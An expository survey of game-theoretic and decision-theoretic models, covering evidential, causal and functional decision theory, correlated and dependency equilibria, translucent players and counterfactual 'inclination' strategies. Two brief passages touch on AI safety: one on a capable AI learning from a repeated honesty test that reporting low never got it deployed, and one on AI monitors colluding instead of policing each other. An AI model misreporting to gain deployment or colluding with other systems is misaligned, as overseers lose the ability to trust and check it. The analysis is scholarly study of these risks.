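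The second row is disputed. Foxabbott and colleagues write that networks of influence diagrams assume a common prior over types, but Gal and Pfeffer say the networks relax this assumption. Gal and Pfeffer's example of the baseball runner supports their claim. In it, Alice and Bob are certain of opposite things and each knows what the other thinks, which no common prior allows.

II-MAIDs and subjective graphs differ most in where agents' mistakes come from. In an II-MAID, the modeller can give an agent any belief, and nothing in the definition explains how the agent acquired it or whether it would last. If a highly capable AI took the honesty test repeatedly, it would find that reporting low never got it deployed, but the II-MAID doesn't determine what the AI would conclude from this. With Spiegler's subjective graphs, an agent's beliefs change whenever the data do, so once we know the graph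 and the data, we can work out exactly which mistakes the agent will make. His agents don't reason about what others believe, but Spiegler suggests that one could add this by making another agent's graph one of the variables.

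## What if choices are linked though neither causes the other?

To check for a Nash equilibrium, we compare each agent's strategies while holding everyone else's fixed. An agent who reasons this way assumes that the others won't change their strategies if it changes its own, which is reasonable if they can't detect the change in time to respond. But some agents are so alike that one's choice is good evidence about another's, even though neither choice affects the other. Two copies of the same program are the extreme case. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about whether such agents should still treat each other's choices as fixed.

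### A Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents

Suppose two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, the first agent's listed first:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whichever action an agent takes, the other takes the same one with probability r. One way to choose is to condition on each act, as if learning that one had done it:

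E[U | cooperate] = 3r

E[U | defect] = r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

Cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71%. This is evidential decision theory.

The other way is to intervene on the act and ask what it would bring about. The other agent doesn't respond, so it cooperates with the same probability q in both cases:

E[U | do(cooperate)] = 3q

E[U | do(defect)] = 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

Defecting is better by 1 + q, however similar the agents are. This is causal decision theory.

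### Which arrow to cut

We can explain the match with a common cause. Suppose the same training gave both agents the same disposition S, which is equally likely to be cooperative or uncooperative. Each agent independently follows the disposition 90% of the time. If A and B are their actions, the graph contains the fork

A ← S → B,

together with arrows from A and B to both payoffs. The actions match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

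Conditioning on A leaves all the arrows in place. S is an unobserved common cause of A and B, so the path between them is open. An agent that learns it has cooperated raises its probability that S is cooperative from 0.5 to 0.9, and its probability that the other agent cooperates from 0.5 to 0.82. It expects a payoff of 2.46 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting.

Intervening on A cuts the arrow S → A. The agent's act is then no evidence about S, and the other agent cooperates with probability 0.5 either way. Cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3. (An agent that could observe S would defect under both theories, because knowing S blocks the path.)

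Both calculations use correct probabilities. A researcher who watched many such pairs would find that 82% of them matched, while one who chose the first agent's action by tossing a coin would find that 50% did. The two theories differ on which figure matters when an agent is deciding what to do.

### Choosing an act or choosing a rule

In a mechanised graph, where each agent's decision rule is a variable, there are two places to intervene. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use this to classify decision theories. Their version of the dilemma has two agents with identical source code, S, which determines both rules:

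A ← Π_A ← S → Π_B → B.

Intervening on the act cuts the arrow Π_A → A, and intervening on the rule cuts the arrow S → Π_A. Neither intervention changes the other agent's behaviour, so an agent that reasons using either one defects.

But if changing Π_A means changing what the source code does wherever it runs, the other agent's rule changes too, and the graph needs an arrow Π_A → Π_B. An agent that intervenes on its rule in this graph cooperates, because it can only choose between a payoff of 3 for both agents and a payoff of 1 for both. MacDermott and colleagues call the first graph physical and this one logical. Functional decision theory uses the logical graph. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replace the intervention on a physical act with one on the output of the agent's decision function.

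In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice depends on whether it intervenes on its act or on its rule. The agent can take a closed box alone, or the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. An agent that conditions on its act expects $990,000 from one box and $11,000 from both, so it takes one box. An agent that intervenes on its act takes both, since its act can't change what is already in the closed box. But the agent's rule affects the prediction as well as the act, so an agent that intervenes on its rule takes one box, even in the physical graph.

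In a second version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the larger one if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the $1 million and compares the payoffs of its options will take both boxes. The predictor usually predicts this and leaves the larger box empty, so such agents get $11,000 on average. Agents that follow a rule of leaving the $1,000 when they see the $1 million get $990,010 on average.

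MacDermott and colleagues list six combinations. Agents that evaluate acts take account of what they have observed, and agents that evaluate rules don't.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition on the act (evidential)** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| **Intervene on the act, physical graph (causal)** | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
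| **Intervene on the act, logical graph** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| **Condition on the rule** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Intervene on the rule, physical graph** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **Intervene on the rule, logical graph (functional)** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it makes no difference whether the agent evaluates acts or rules, because it observes nothing before it chooses. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this is true of identical agents in any normal-form game. The agent's choice in these games depends on whether it conditions or intervenes, and on the graph in which it does so.

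The mechanised graph also helps avoid badly defined problems. Suppose an agent facing two transparent boxes takes only the larger box if it is empty, and both if it is full. If the predictor has to forecast what the agent will do, every forecast is wrong, and the graph would contain a cycle, with arrows from the act to the prediction and back. There is no cycle if the prediction depends on the agent's rule instead.

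However, the modeller has to choose between the physical and the logical graph by deciding what it means to change a rule, since the game doesn't determine which is right, and the verdict follows from that decision. MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover the effects of a logical intervention. By contrast, we can estimate evidential probabilities by observing similar agents, and causal ones by assigning actions at random in a way that no predictor could foresee. It is even less clear how to treat agents that are only similar, such as the pair that match 82% of the time.

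Programs can meet exact copies of themselves, which people rarely do. MacDermott and colleagues note that some AI safety proposals have several systems police one another, in the hope that mutual defection will keep them honest. But systems that treat each other's choices as linked to their own might collude instead.

### Correlated equilibrium

Actions can be correlated even if every agent holds the others' behaviour fixed. In 1974, Robert Aumann defined correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator picks a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only its own part. It is an equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying. Let p(b | a) be the probability that the mediator has recommended b to the other agent, given that it has recommended a to this one. For every recommendation a and every alternative a′,

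Σ_b p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b p(b | a) × u(a′, b).

The same probabilities appear on both sides, so an agent that considers disobeying assumes that the other will still obey.

Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, illustrates this with a game of Aumann's:

| | Second agent yields | Second agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
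| **First agent insists** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator tells both agents to yield half of the time, tells only the first to insist a quarter of the time, and tells only the second to insist the remaining quarter. An agent with a recommendation to insist knows that the other will yield, and prefers 7 to 6. An agent with a recommendation to yield gives a probability of 2/3 to the other yielding, so yielding and insisting are both worth 14/3. Neither agent gains by disobeying, and each averages 5.25. In the Nash equilibrium where both agents randomise independently, each gets only 14/3, or about 4.67. (Spohn prints a weaker definition, in which an agent must decide whether to disobey before it hears the recommendation, but his results for this game match Aumann's.)

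The mediator's draw is a common cause of the two actions, like the shared disposition S. But each agent sees its recommendation before it acts, and conditioning on that recommendation blocks the path between the actions. The agent's own act then gives it no further evidence about the other's, so evidential and causal reasoning lead to the same choice.

A mediator can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent told to cooperate would do better by defecting, whatever the mediator told the other agent. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium.

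### When the causal structure makes no difference

In 1987, Aumann argued that rational agents would play a correlated equilibrium. His model describes each possible state of the world completely, including what every agent does. An agent is Bayes rational if its action maximises its expected utility given its beliefs in that state. Hédoin (2016) emphasises in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that Aumann's claim depends on the controversial assumption that the agents share a common prior.

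In Aumann's model, a state in which an agent cooperates doesn't determine what would have happened if it had defected. In 2006, Oliver Board added a causal structure that does. An agent is causally rational if no other action would have given it a higher expected utility, taking into account how the others would have acted. Board proved that Bayes rationality and causal rationality coincide if the agents' choices are causally independent. The agent can then evaluate an alternative using its existing beliefs about the others, so the model doesn't need the causal structure.

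Suppose one of the similar agents has decided to cooperate and so believes that the other will cooperate with probability 0.82. Its expected payoff is 2.46. If it kept the same belief but defected, its expected payoff would be 0.82 × 5 + 0.18 × 1 = 4.28, so cooperating is neither Bayes rational nor, under independence, causally rational. An evidential reasoner would instead evaluate defection using a probability of 0.18 that the other cooperates, which gives an expected payoff of only 1.72.

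Board's result supports using payoff tables, since a table and the agents' beliefs are enough to judge rationality when choices are independent. But the result assumes independence, so it can't establish whether a particular group of agents' choices are independent.

### Agents who might be found out

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops the assumption that a player can change strategy without affecting what the other players choose. In its main example, two firms decide whether to sue each other. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, so the decision might leak. Suppose suing is worth 1, being sued costs 200, and each firm thinks there is a 1% chance that a plan to sue will leak and make the other firm sue as well. Suing then has an expected value of 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1, so neither firm sues.

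Halpern and Pass represent this with a function that takes a state, an agent and a new strategy, and gives the state that would result if the agent switched to that strategy. The other agents may behave differently in the new state. An agent is rational if, for every alternative strategy s′,

E[u(s, what the others do now)] ≥ E[u(s′, what the others would do after the switch)].

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes that the other will cooperate, but would detect a switch to defection with probability α and then defect too. Valerio Capraro and Joseph Halpern describe such beliefs in *Translucent Players* (2016). Cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth α + 5(1 − α) = 5 − 4α, so cooperation is rational if α is at least 1/2. The threshold for the similar agents is higher, at 5/7, because a similar agent who cooperates expects the other to cooperate only with probability r,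 whereas a cooperator here is certain of it.

Since Halpern and Pass allow any beliefs about how others would respond, they can rule out very few strategies. They call a strategy minimax dominated if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. No beliefs could justify such a strategy, but any other strategy can be justified by some beliefs. Cooperation is not ruled out because it can bring 3, while defection can bring as little as 1. Defection is not ruled out either.

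Their main theorem concerns agents who are rational, believe that the others would stay rational even if they themselves switched strategies, believe that the others believe this too, and so on. These agents can play exactly the strategies that remain after we repeatedly delete the minimax dominated ones. If they also know each other's strategies, each must get at least the payoff it could guarantee for itself, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet this condition. But if nobody's switch would affect the others' strategies or beliefs, the theory reduces to ordinary game theory, and only defection remains.

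A leak is an ordinary causal link. If it is real, a causal decision theorist can add it to the graph and cooperate for the same reason as Halpern and Pass's agents. Halpern and Pass chose not to model leaks as moves in a game tree, partly because agents could then respond to leaks about responses to leaks, and so on without end. Their approach avoids this, but it also permits beliefs with no mechanism behind them. For example, an agent may believe that a stranger in a sealed room would match its choice, and the theory treats this belief like any other.

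The link is more definite when agents act through programs that can read each other. In a program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz defined in 2004, each agent submits a program that takes the other's program as input. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both agents submit it, both get 3, and an agent that switched to any other program would get at most 1. The graph has an arrow from each program to the other agent's action, so this case also involves causation.

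### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's proposal is more radical because it changes how agents evaluate alternatives, without assuming that one act affects another. A dependency equilibrium is a joint distribution p over the agents' actions. For every action a that an agent takes with positive probability, and every alternative a′,

Σ_b p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b p(b | a′) × u(a′, b).

The only difference from correlated equilibrium is on the right-hand side, where p(b | a′) replaces p(b | a). Each agent judges an alternative a′ by what the other agent tends to do when the first agent takes a′.

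If the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, this condition requires both actions to have the same conditional expected utility. When the agents choose each action half of the time, the utilities are equal only at r = 5/7, where each action yields 15/7, or about 2.14. The pair with r = 0.82 is not in a dependency equilibrium, because they defect half of the time even though cooperating has a higher conditional expected utility.

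If both agents always cooperate, defection has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Spohn solves this by treating the equilibrium as a limit of distributions in which every combination of actions is possible. For example, suppose both agents defect with probability ε, only the first defects with probability ε², and only the second defects with the same probability ε². An agent that defects then meets another defector with probability

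ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε).

As ε shrinks, this approaches 1. Defecting is then worth about 1 and cooperating about 3, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because it is a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

This verdict depends on how we choose the distributions. If defections were independent mistakes, an agent that defected would nearly always meet a cooperator and get about 5. Cooperation is optimal only if the other agent defects in at least half of the cases where this one does, the same threshold as for α above. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, not that it describes how the agents would behave. *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) proposes two alternative definitions for such cases. Under one slightly stricter version, according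 to *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025), not every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

Dependency equilibria can be much better for everyone. Spohn shows that any combination of pure strategies is a dependency equilibrium if each agent gets at least as much from it as from some Nash equilibrium. The highest payoffs that both agents can get equally in the two games are:

| | Nash equilibrium | Correlated equilibrium | Dependency equilibrium |
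|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Yield or insist** | 4.67 | 5.25 | 6 |

Dependency equilibria can be strange. Suppose two agents each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. The agents could match every time, showing heads and tails equally often. The second agent would always lose, but this is still a dependency equilibrium because that agent expects to lose whichever side it shows. If the first agent's choice is independent of the second's, the second could win half the time by tossing its coin.

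A game usually has many dependency equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) contrasts the Nash equilibria of a typical game, which are isolated points, with its dependency equilibria, which lie in a high-dimensional set. The paper studies an intermediate concept based on a graph of the agents. Undirected edges in the graph show which agents' choices may depend on each other. A modeller can use such a graph to let the choices of two copies of a program be linked while treating everyone else's as independent.

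### Spohn's causal defence

Spohn had defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1978, and he recognised that his new equilibria looked like a causal mistake. If each agent's choice depended on the other's, there would be a causal loop. His solution is to separate the act from the decision, meaning the agent's state of having made up its mind. The decisions come earlier, and he draws a double arrow between them:

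act A ← decision A ↔ decision B → act B.

He argues that neither act affects the other, but that the decisions extend over time, so influence can pass back and forth between them without forming a causal loop. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, an agent that made up its mind long ago may have influenced the prediction, and can take one box for ordinary causal reasons.

Spohn raises the objection that the prisoners in the original story sit in separate cells and can't communicate. He accepts that deleting the double arrow could represent this, and that defection would then be the only rational choice. But he thinks the prisoners should regard their decisions as entangled even without communication, because doing so maximises each prisoner's conditional expected utility.

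This is the weakest step in his argument. The prisoners would benefit if their decisions were linked, but that is no evidence that the decisions are linked. If they had talked beforehand, or had the same training, the graph should show the conversation or the training. A shared past is a common cause, so we again have to decide whether to cut the arrow from it.

### The case for treating the other's choice as fixed

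Causal decision theorists argue that you should defect whatever the other agent does. If it cooperates, defecting gives you 5 instead of 3, and if it defects, defecting gives you 1 instead of 0. A friend who could see the other agent's choice and wanted the best for you would tell you to defect in both cases. It would be odd to reject this advice only because you can't see the choice yourself.

Evidential reasoning also seems to confuse a sign of a good outcome with a way to bring it about. In the earlier example, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, so someone who quits smoking to lower their risk makes a mistake, because quitting doesn't change their genes. The graph for the similar agents has the same fork, with the disposition S in place of the gene. Cooperating gives an agent good news about S but doesn't change S or the other agent's choice.

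Defenders of this view add that a game in normal form, the kind written as a payoff table, by definition assumes that no agent's choice influences another's. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cites William Harper and Robert Stalnaker, who both held this position. If one agent's choice does influence another's, the agents are playing a different game, and the modeller should add the missing arrow between their choices.

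Bonanno traces the dispute to the agents' beliefs. If a choice is rational whenever it is the best one given the agent's preferences and beliefs, then someone who believes that the other will match their choice is rational to cooperate. By the same standard, people who sold their homes because they expected the world to end in May 2011 were rational too. To criticise either choice, we need a standard for beliefs. One such standard, which Bonanno calls independence, requires an agent to consider the same set of actions possible for the other, whatever action it imagines taking itself. This rules out certainty that the other will match, but not the beliefs of the agents with r = 0.82, who consider both actions possible either way. To rule those out, we would also have to require the probabilities to stay the same.

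Soares and Benja Fallenstein object in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that causal decision theory prescribes low-scoring actions in a broad class of problems where high scores are possible. Among the similar agents, cooperators average 2.46 and defectors 1.72. Causal decision theorists answer that the cooperators were lucky in their partners, since 82% of them met another cooperator. With the same partners, they would have averaged 4.28 by defecting.

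Causal reasoning can support cooperation between similar agents when it is used to design their training. The designer can intervene on S, which affects both agents. Each agent averages 2.89 if S is cooperative and 1.29 if it is uncooperative. A designer who reasons causally should therefore make both agents cooperative, although an agent that reasons causally should still defect when it acts.

*Evidential equilibria* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2013) reports evidence that people in one-shot games often treat their own choice as a sign of what others will choose. A model that assumes players choose independently may therefore predict their behaviour badly, even if causal decision theorists are right that this reasoning is a mistake.

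The causal argument is least convincing for exact copies. If two machines run the same deterministic program on the same input, one can defect while the other cooperates only if something malfunctions. The causal decision theorist still counts the payoff of 5 as a reason to defect, because changing one machine's output would leave the other's alone. A functional decision theorist replies that this is the wrong change to consider, since the agent is working out what the program does, and both machines run it. Experiments can't settle this, because both sides agree that altering one machine's output would change one action and altering the shared code would change both. They disagree about which alteration is more like making a decision.

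## Can following or overriding an inclination beat an equilibrium strategy?

An agent's disposition can be evidence about the agent's own circumstances as well as about similar agents. For example, a poker player may feel like folding because she has half noticed something in her opponent's face. In *Counterfactual Rationality*, Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim (2025) propose a version of game theory in which agents can use such inclinations, and argue that agents can do better this way than with the usual equilibrium strategies.

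### Three ways to act

One of their examples, introduced by Bareinboim and two co-authors in 2015, is a casino with two slot machines. Gamblers choose a machine on impulse, depending on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The casino knows this pattern, so it can predict which machine a gambler will prefer and adjust the chance of winning.

| | Machine the gambler prefers | Other machine |
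|---|---|---|
| **Sober gambler** | 10% | 50% |
| **Drunk gambler** | 20% | 40% |

If half of the gamblers are drunk, those who follow their impulse win 15% of the time. (Maiti and colleagues give 10%, which doesn't match their table.) An inspector who assigns machines at random finds a win rate of 30%, the legal minimum. But a gambler who notices which machine she is about to play and plays the other one wins 45% of the time, even if she knows nothing about the blinking lights.

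In general, suppose an agent is inclined towards x′ and acts by a rule h, so that its action is x = h(x′). The framework has three kinds of action:

- The agent follows its inclination, so h(x′) = x′.
- The agent sets its action deliberately and ignores the inclination, so h is constant. Ordinary game theory uses this kind of action.
- The agent notes its inclination and then decides, so h can be any rule, including one that always opposes the inclination.

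Maiti and colleagues match these with Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and call the third kind counterfactual. To choose h well, the gambler needs to know how people who were about to play one machine would have done on the other. An experimenter can measure this by interrupting gamblers just before they play, recording their choices, and assigning them machines at random.

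This method assumes that an agent's inclinations stay the same once it starts to override them. A gambler who always switches might begin to feel inclined towards the machine she expects to end up playing. The casino could also change its odds if it noticed gamblers switching, so we have to consider how other agents respond.

### Two dilemmas with the same payoff table

In the causal Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner faces hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence or the skill of a lawyer. The circumstances are adverse with probability 0.6, independently for each prisoner. They affect both the sentences and what each prisoner feels inclined to do.

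In the first environment, prisoners feel inclined to cooperate when their circumstances are favourable and to defect when they are adverse. This gives the following average payoffs, with the first prisoner's listed first:

| | Second follows inclination | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First follows inclination** | 0, 0 | −0.2, −5.3 | 0, −2.4 |
| **First cooperates** | −5.3, −0.2 | −1, −1 | −7, −0.5 |
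| **First defects** | −2.4, 0 | −0.5, −7 | −1.9, −1.9 |

If both prisoners act deliberately, they face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and both defect and get −1.9 each. But each does better by following their inclination, whichever of the three actions the other takes, so both follow it and get 0 each.

In the second environment, the inclinations are reversed. The payoffs for deliberate actions don't change, because a deliberate action is independent of the circumstances, so an experimenter who assigned actions at random couldn't tell the two environments apart. But if both prisoners follow their inclinations, they now get about −2.4 each, and a prisoner who follows their inclination against a defector gets −8.9.

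Prisoners in the second environment can still get 0 each by doing the opposite of what they feel inclined to do. Maiti and colleagues describe how they could get there. If one prisoner stops following their inclination and defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −8.9. The other then defects too, and both get −1.9. If one of them now opposes their inclination, that prisoner gets 0 and the defector gets −2.4, so the defector also switches to opposing. Maiti and colleagues reproduced this sequence with two learning programs, allowing one of them to use another kind of action every 20,000 steps.

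### What the theorems establish

Maiti and Bareinboim (2026), in *Sequential Causal Games*, extend the framework to games with several moves. They prove that for any game tree, there are two sequential causal games that give the same payoffs as the tree for all deliberate strategies. In one, following inclinations gives every agent more than a given Nash equilibrium of the tree does, and in the other it gives every agent less.

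The proof adds a bonus to the payoffs, which we can illustrate with matching pennies. Each agent shows heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let r₁ be this ordinary payoff and let U be the side the first agent feels inclined to show, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. The first agent's new payoff is

r₁(x₁, x₂) + M × (1[U = x₁] − ½),

where 1[U = x₁] is 1 if the agent's action matches its inclination and 0 if not. A deliberate action matches U half the time, so the bonus averages zero. An agent that follows its inclination always matches U and gains M/2, which is positive or negative depending on the sign of M.

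A game tree therefore doesn't determine how well agents would do by following their inclinations. But the proof inserts a reward for following them, so it isn't evidence that inclinations are often useful. Maiti and Bareinboim state a similar theorem for Markov games, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions. Their proof changes only one agent's payoff, and only if that agent randomises in equilibrium.

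Another theorem shows that sequential causal games have the same size advantage over game trees that MAIDs have. Any finite game tree with perfect recall has an equivalent sequential causal game that, when stored compactly, is at most a constant factor larger than the tree and sometimes exponentially smaller.

If the other agents' strategies are fixed, an agent's best counterfactual strategy is at least as good as its best deliberate one, because the agent can always choose a constant h and ignore its inclination. As with free observations, this guarantee fails when other agents can respond.

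### Is an inclination just a private signal?

We can represent the causal Prisoner's Dilemma as an ordinary MAID by adding a chance variable for each prisoner's inclination. An arrow runs from the prisoner's circumstances to the inclination, and an information edge runs from the inclination to the decision. Each prisoner then has four pure strategies: follow the inclination, oppose it, always cooperate, or always defect. This is a Bayesian game in which each prisoner's inclination is their private type.

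Ordinary game theory solves this game. In the second environment, defecting is better than following or cooperating, whatever the other prisoner does. Once we delete those two strategies, opposing is better than defecting. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both prisoners to oppose their inclinations and get 0. The improvement from −1.9 to 0 comes from giving the prisoners a useful signal, not from a different standard of rationality.

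Maiti and colleagues accept that one can convert their games into ordinary payoff tables, but they argue that filling in the larger table requires a causal model, and that a table doesn't show how an agent would carry out an action such as opposing its inclination. Both points are true of tables, but a MAID that includes the inclinations contains this information.

They also argue that the causal structure helps agents learn a game when they can't see each other's inclinations. In their method, both prisoners first act at random, and each records their own inclination, both actions and the payoffs. Suppose one prisoner looks only at rounds in which she felt inclined to cooperate and both cooperated. In about 60% of these rounds the payoffs average −1.5 each, and in the rest they average −1 each. The two groups correspond to the other prisoner's two possible inclinations, so she can use them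 to work out the full payoff table. The method works only if she can tell the groups apart. It makes good use of the causal structure, but someone with the MAID described above could use it too.

### When an extra option hurts

Their last reply is that their own concept of equilibrium depends on sorting actions into kinds. They motivate it with a game in which one agent loses by being able to oppose its inclination:

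| | Second follows inclination | Second acts deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| **First follows inclination** | −2, 2 | −2, −2 |
| **First acts deliberately** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **First opposes inclination** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the first agent can't oppose its inclination, it acts deliberately, the second agent follows its own inclination, and both get 0. If the first agent can oppose its inclination, it does better by opposing it, whatever the second agent does. The second agent then does better by acting deliberately, and both get −1. The first agent would therefore like to give up the option to oppose its inclination, provided the second agent knows it has given it up.

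Maiti and colleagues model this with a preliminary game, called the layer selection game, in which each agent chooses which kinds of action to allow itself. Its payoffs are the equilibrium payoffs of the restricted games that follow. A causal Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to the kinds of action that agents use in an equilibrium of the layer selection game. They prove that a causal Nash equilibrium always exists, and Maiti and Bareinboim extend this result to sequential causal games with a finite number of moves.

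In the example, the first agent can restrict itself to deliberate actions while the second allows itself both to follow and to act deliberately. Neither gains by changing its restriction, and both get 0. However, the authors' table of payoffs for the layer selection game has a second equilibrium, which they don't mention. If the second agent allows itself only deliberate actions, the first does best by keeping the option to oppose, and both get −1. (Trembling-hand perfection would exclude this equilibrium, because the second agent loses nothing by also allowing itself to follow.)

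Restricting oneself is a form of commitment, so it has to be credible. Once the second agent follows its inclination, the first could get 2 instead of 0 by opposing after all. Maiti and colleagues suggest that an agent can rule this out by refusing to observe its own inclination, but the other agent would have to be able to verify the refusal.

Both papers include a theorem on the "dominance of causal strategies". The theorem is that if the layer selection game has an equilibrium without randomisation, no agent at that equilibrium gains by being the only one to switch to different kinds of action. This follows directly from the definition of equilibrium in that game. It doesn't mean that agents get more than in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

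Agents can also do worse when they are able to follow their inclinations. Suppose two agents each guess the result of their own hidden coin toss, and a correct guess adds 1 to the guesser's payoff but subtracts 2 from the other agent's. If both guess deliberately, each is right half the time and averages 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Now suppose their inclinations are always correct. Whatever the other does, each agent averages 0.5 more by following its inclination than by guessing deliberately, so both follow their inclinations and get 1 − 2 = −1. For the same reason, this is also the outcome in every causal Nash equilibrium.

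### Poker and the repeated dilemma

Maiti and Bareinboim test counterfactual strategies in Kuhn poker, a simplified game played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, then they play a single round of betting. In their version, a player's body language affects the opponent's intuition, which indicates the player's real card with probability 0.8 and otherwise the other card the player might have.

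One side can use these intuitions, while the other plays the equilibrium strategy for ordinary Kuhn poker. The players alternate roles over many hands. In the paper's plot, cumulative winnings rise steadily for the side with the intuitions.

Suppose you check with a queen and your opponent bets. An equilibrium opponent always bets with a king here and bluffs with a jack a third of the time, so the chance of a bluff is 1/4. Calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king, for an average of −1, the same as folding. Suppose you can also read the tell. If it indicates a jack, the probability of a bluff rises to 0.2/0.35, or 57%, and calling is worth about 0.29. If it indicates a king, folding is better. Overall, you average −0.55, which is 0.45 better than without the tell.

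The experiment therefore measures the value of information that only one side has, against an opponent who doesn't adapt. An opponent who knew about the tell would change how often they bluffed, but the extra information still couldn't hurt the player who had it, because one player's gain in poker is the other's loss. In such games, a player's equilibrium payoff is the most they can guarantee themselves, and the extra options that information provides can't lower it.

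The other experiment repeats the causal Prisoner's Dilemma, with new circumstances in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. In the first environment, an opponent who follows their inclination defects 60% of the time, so tit-for-tat does the same, but a round late. Its actions therefore tell us nothing about the current circumstances. From the payoffs above, tit-for-tat averages

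0.6 × (−2.4) + 0.4 × (−5.3) = −3.56,

while the intuitive player averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08. Always defecting would earn −2.4 against the same opponent, which is the most that any deliberate strategy can earn. In the second environment, the result is reversed, with −1.56 for tit-for-tat and −4.28 for the player who follows inclinations.

These results are also against fixed opponents. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium strategy when both players know the number of rounds, because each would gain by defecting in the last round, although Maiti and Bareinboim describe it as one. In the first environment, a tit-for-tat player who could also sense their own inclinations would do better to follow them.

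### Leaders and followers

Thumm (2025), in *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, independently extended the 2025 framework to games in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move. He compared the equilibria of these games with those of the ordinary leader-follower game in 50 randomly generated games and 50 runs of hand-made examples. The agents' total payoff was the same under both in all 100. Leaders chose to follow their inclinations in 96% of cases, but their inclinations led to the same actions they would have chosen deliberately.

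Thumm concludes that gains from causal reasoning are incompatible with equilibrium concepts based on best responses. He argues that followers respond only to the leader's action, and that a good instinct selects the same action as deliberate reasoning. But this leaves out inclinations that carry information about hidden circumstances, which no deliberate action can reproduce. If the prisoners in the first environment moved one after the other, both could follow their inclinations and avoid prison. Neither could do better, so this would be an equilibrium, while prisoners who chose deliberately would still get −1.9 each. Thumm's experiments show that an inclination adds nothing when it duplicates deliberate reasoning.

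### Hidden common causes

Maiti and Bareinboim describe MAIDs as "fundamentally associational", meaning their arrows represent only probabilistic dependence or information. This description fits Koller and Milch's original diagrams, but not causal games, whose arrows can be used to predict the effects of interventions. Maiti and colleagues do discuss causal games, but object that these games lack Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactuals), neglect hidden common causes, can't represent natural inclinations, and evaluate counterfactuals wrongly. The first objection is too strong, since Hammond and colleagues define questions at all three levels for games.

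The objection about hidden common causes is more serious. A causal game can include a variable that no agent observes, such as the prisoners' circumstances, but it assumes that the graph shows every common cause of its variables.

In the casino, for example, we could leave drunkenness and the blinking lights out of the graph and include only the gambler's inclination, her action and the result. We would then need an arrow from inclination to result, because the odds depend on which machine she prefers. In a causal game, this arrow would wrongly imply that changing her inclination, say by hypnosis, would change the odds. Maiti and colleagues can instead mark inclination and result as sharing an unknown cause. This is an advantage when we can measure inclinations but don't know what produces them. *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, another paper by Maiti and Bareinboim, argues that ignoring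 such causes can lead standard learning methods to poor policies.

### The other causal Nash equilibrium

Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, had already used the same term for something different. Their agents don't know which causal model is true. Agent i assigns a probability pᵢ(g) to each possible model g, and evaluates a combination of actions a by

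Σ_c uᵢ(c) × Σ_g P_g(c | do(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) × pᵢ(g),

where c is an outcome and uᵢ(c) is its value to agent i. In equilibrium, no agent can increase this sum by changing its own action. For example, two farmers who share a river might disagree about whether fertiliser or irrigation increases their harvests, and each would choose the best action according to their own beliefs. All actions in this framework are deliberate, and Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes.

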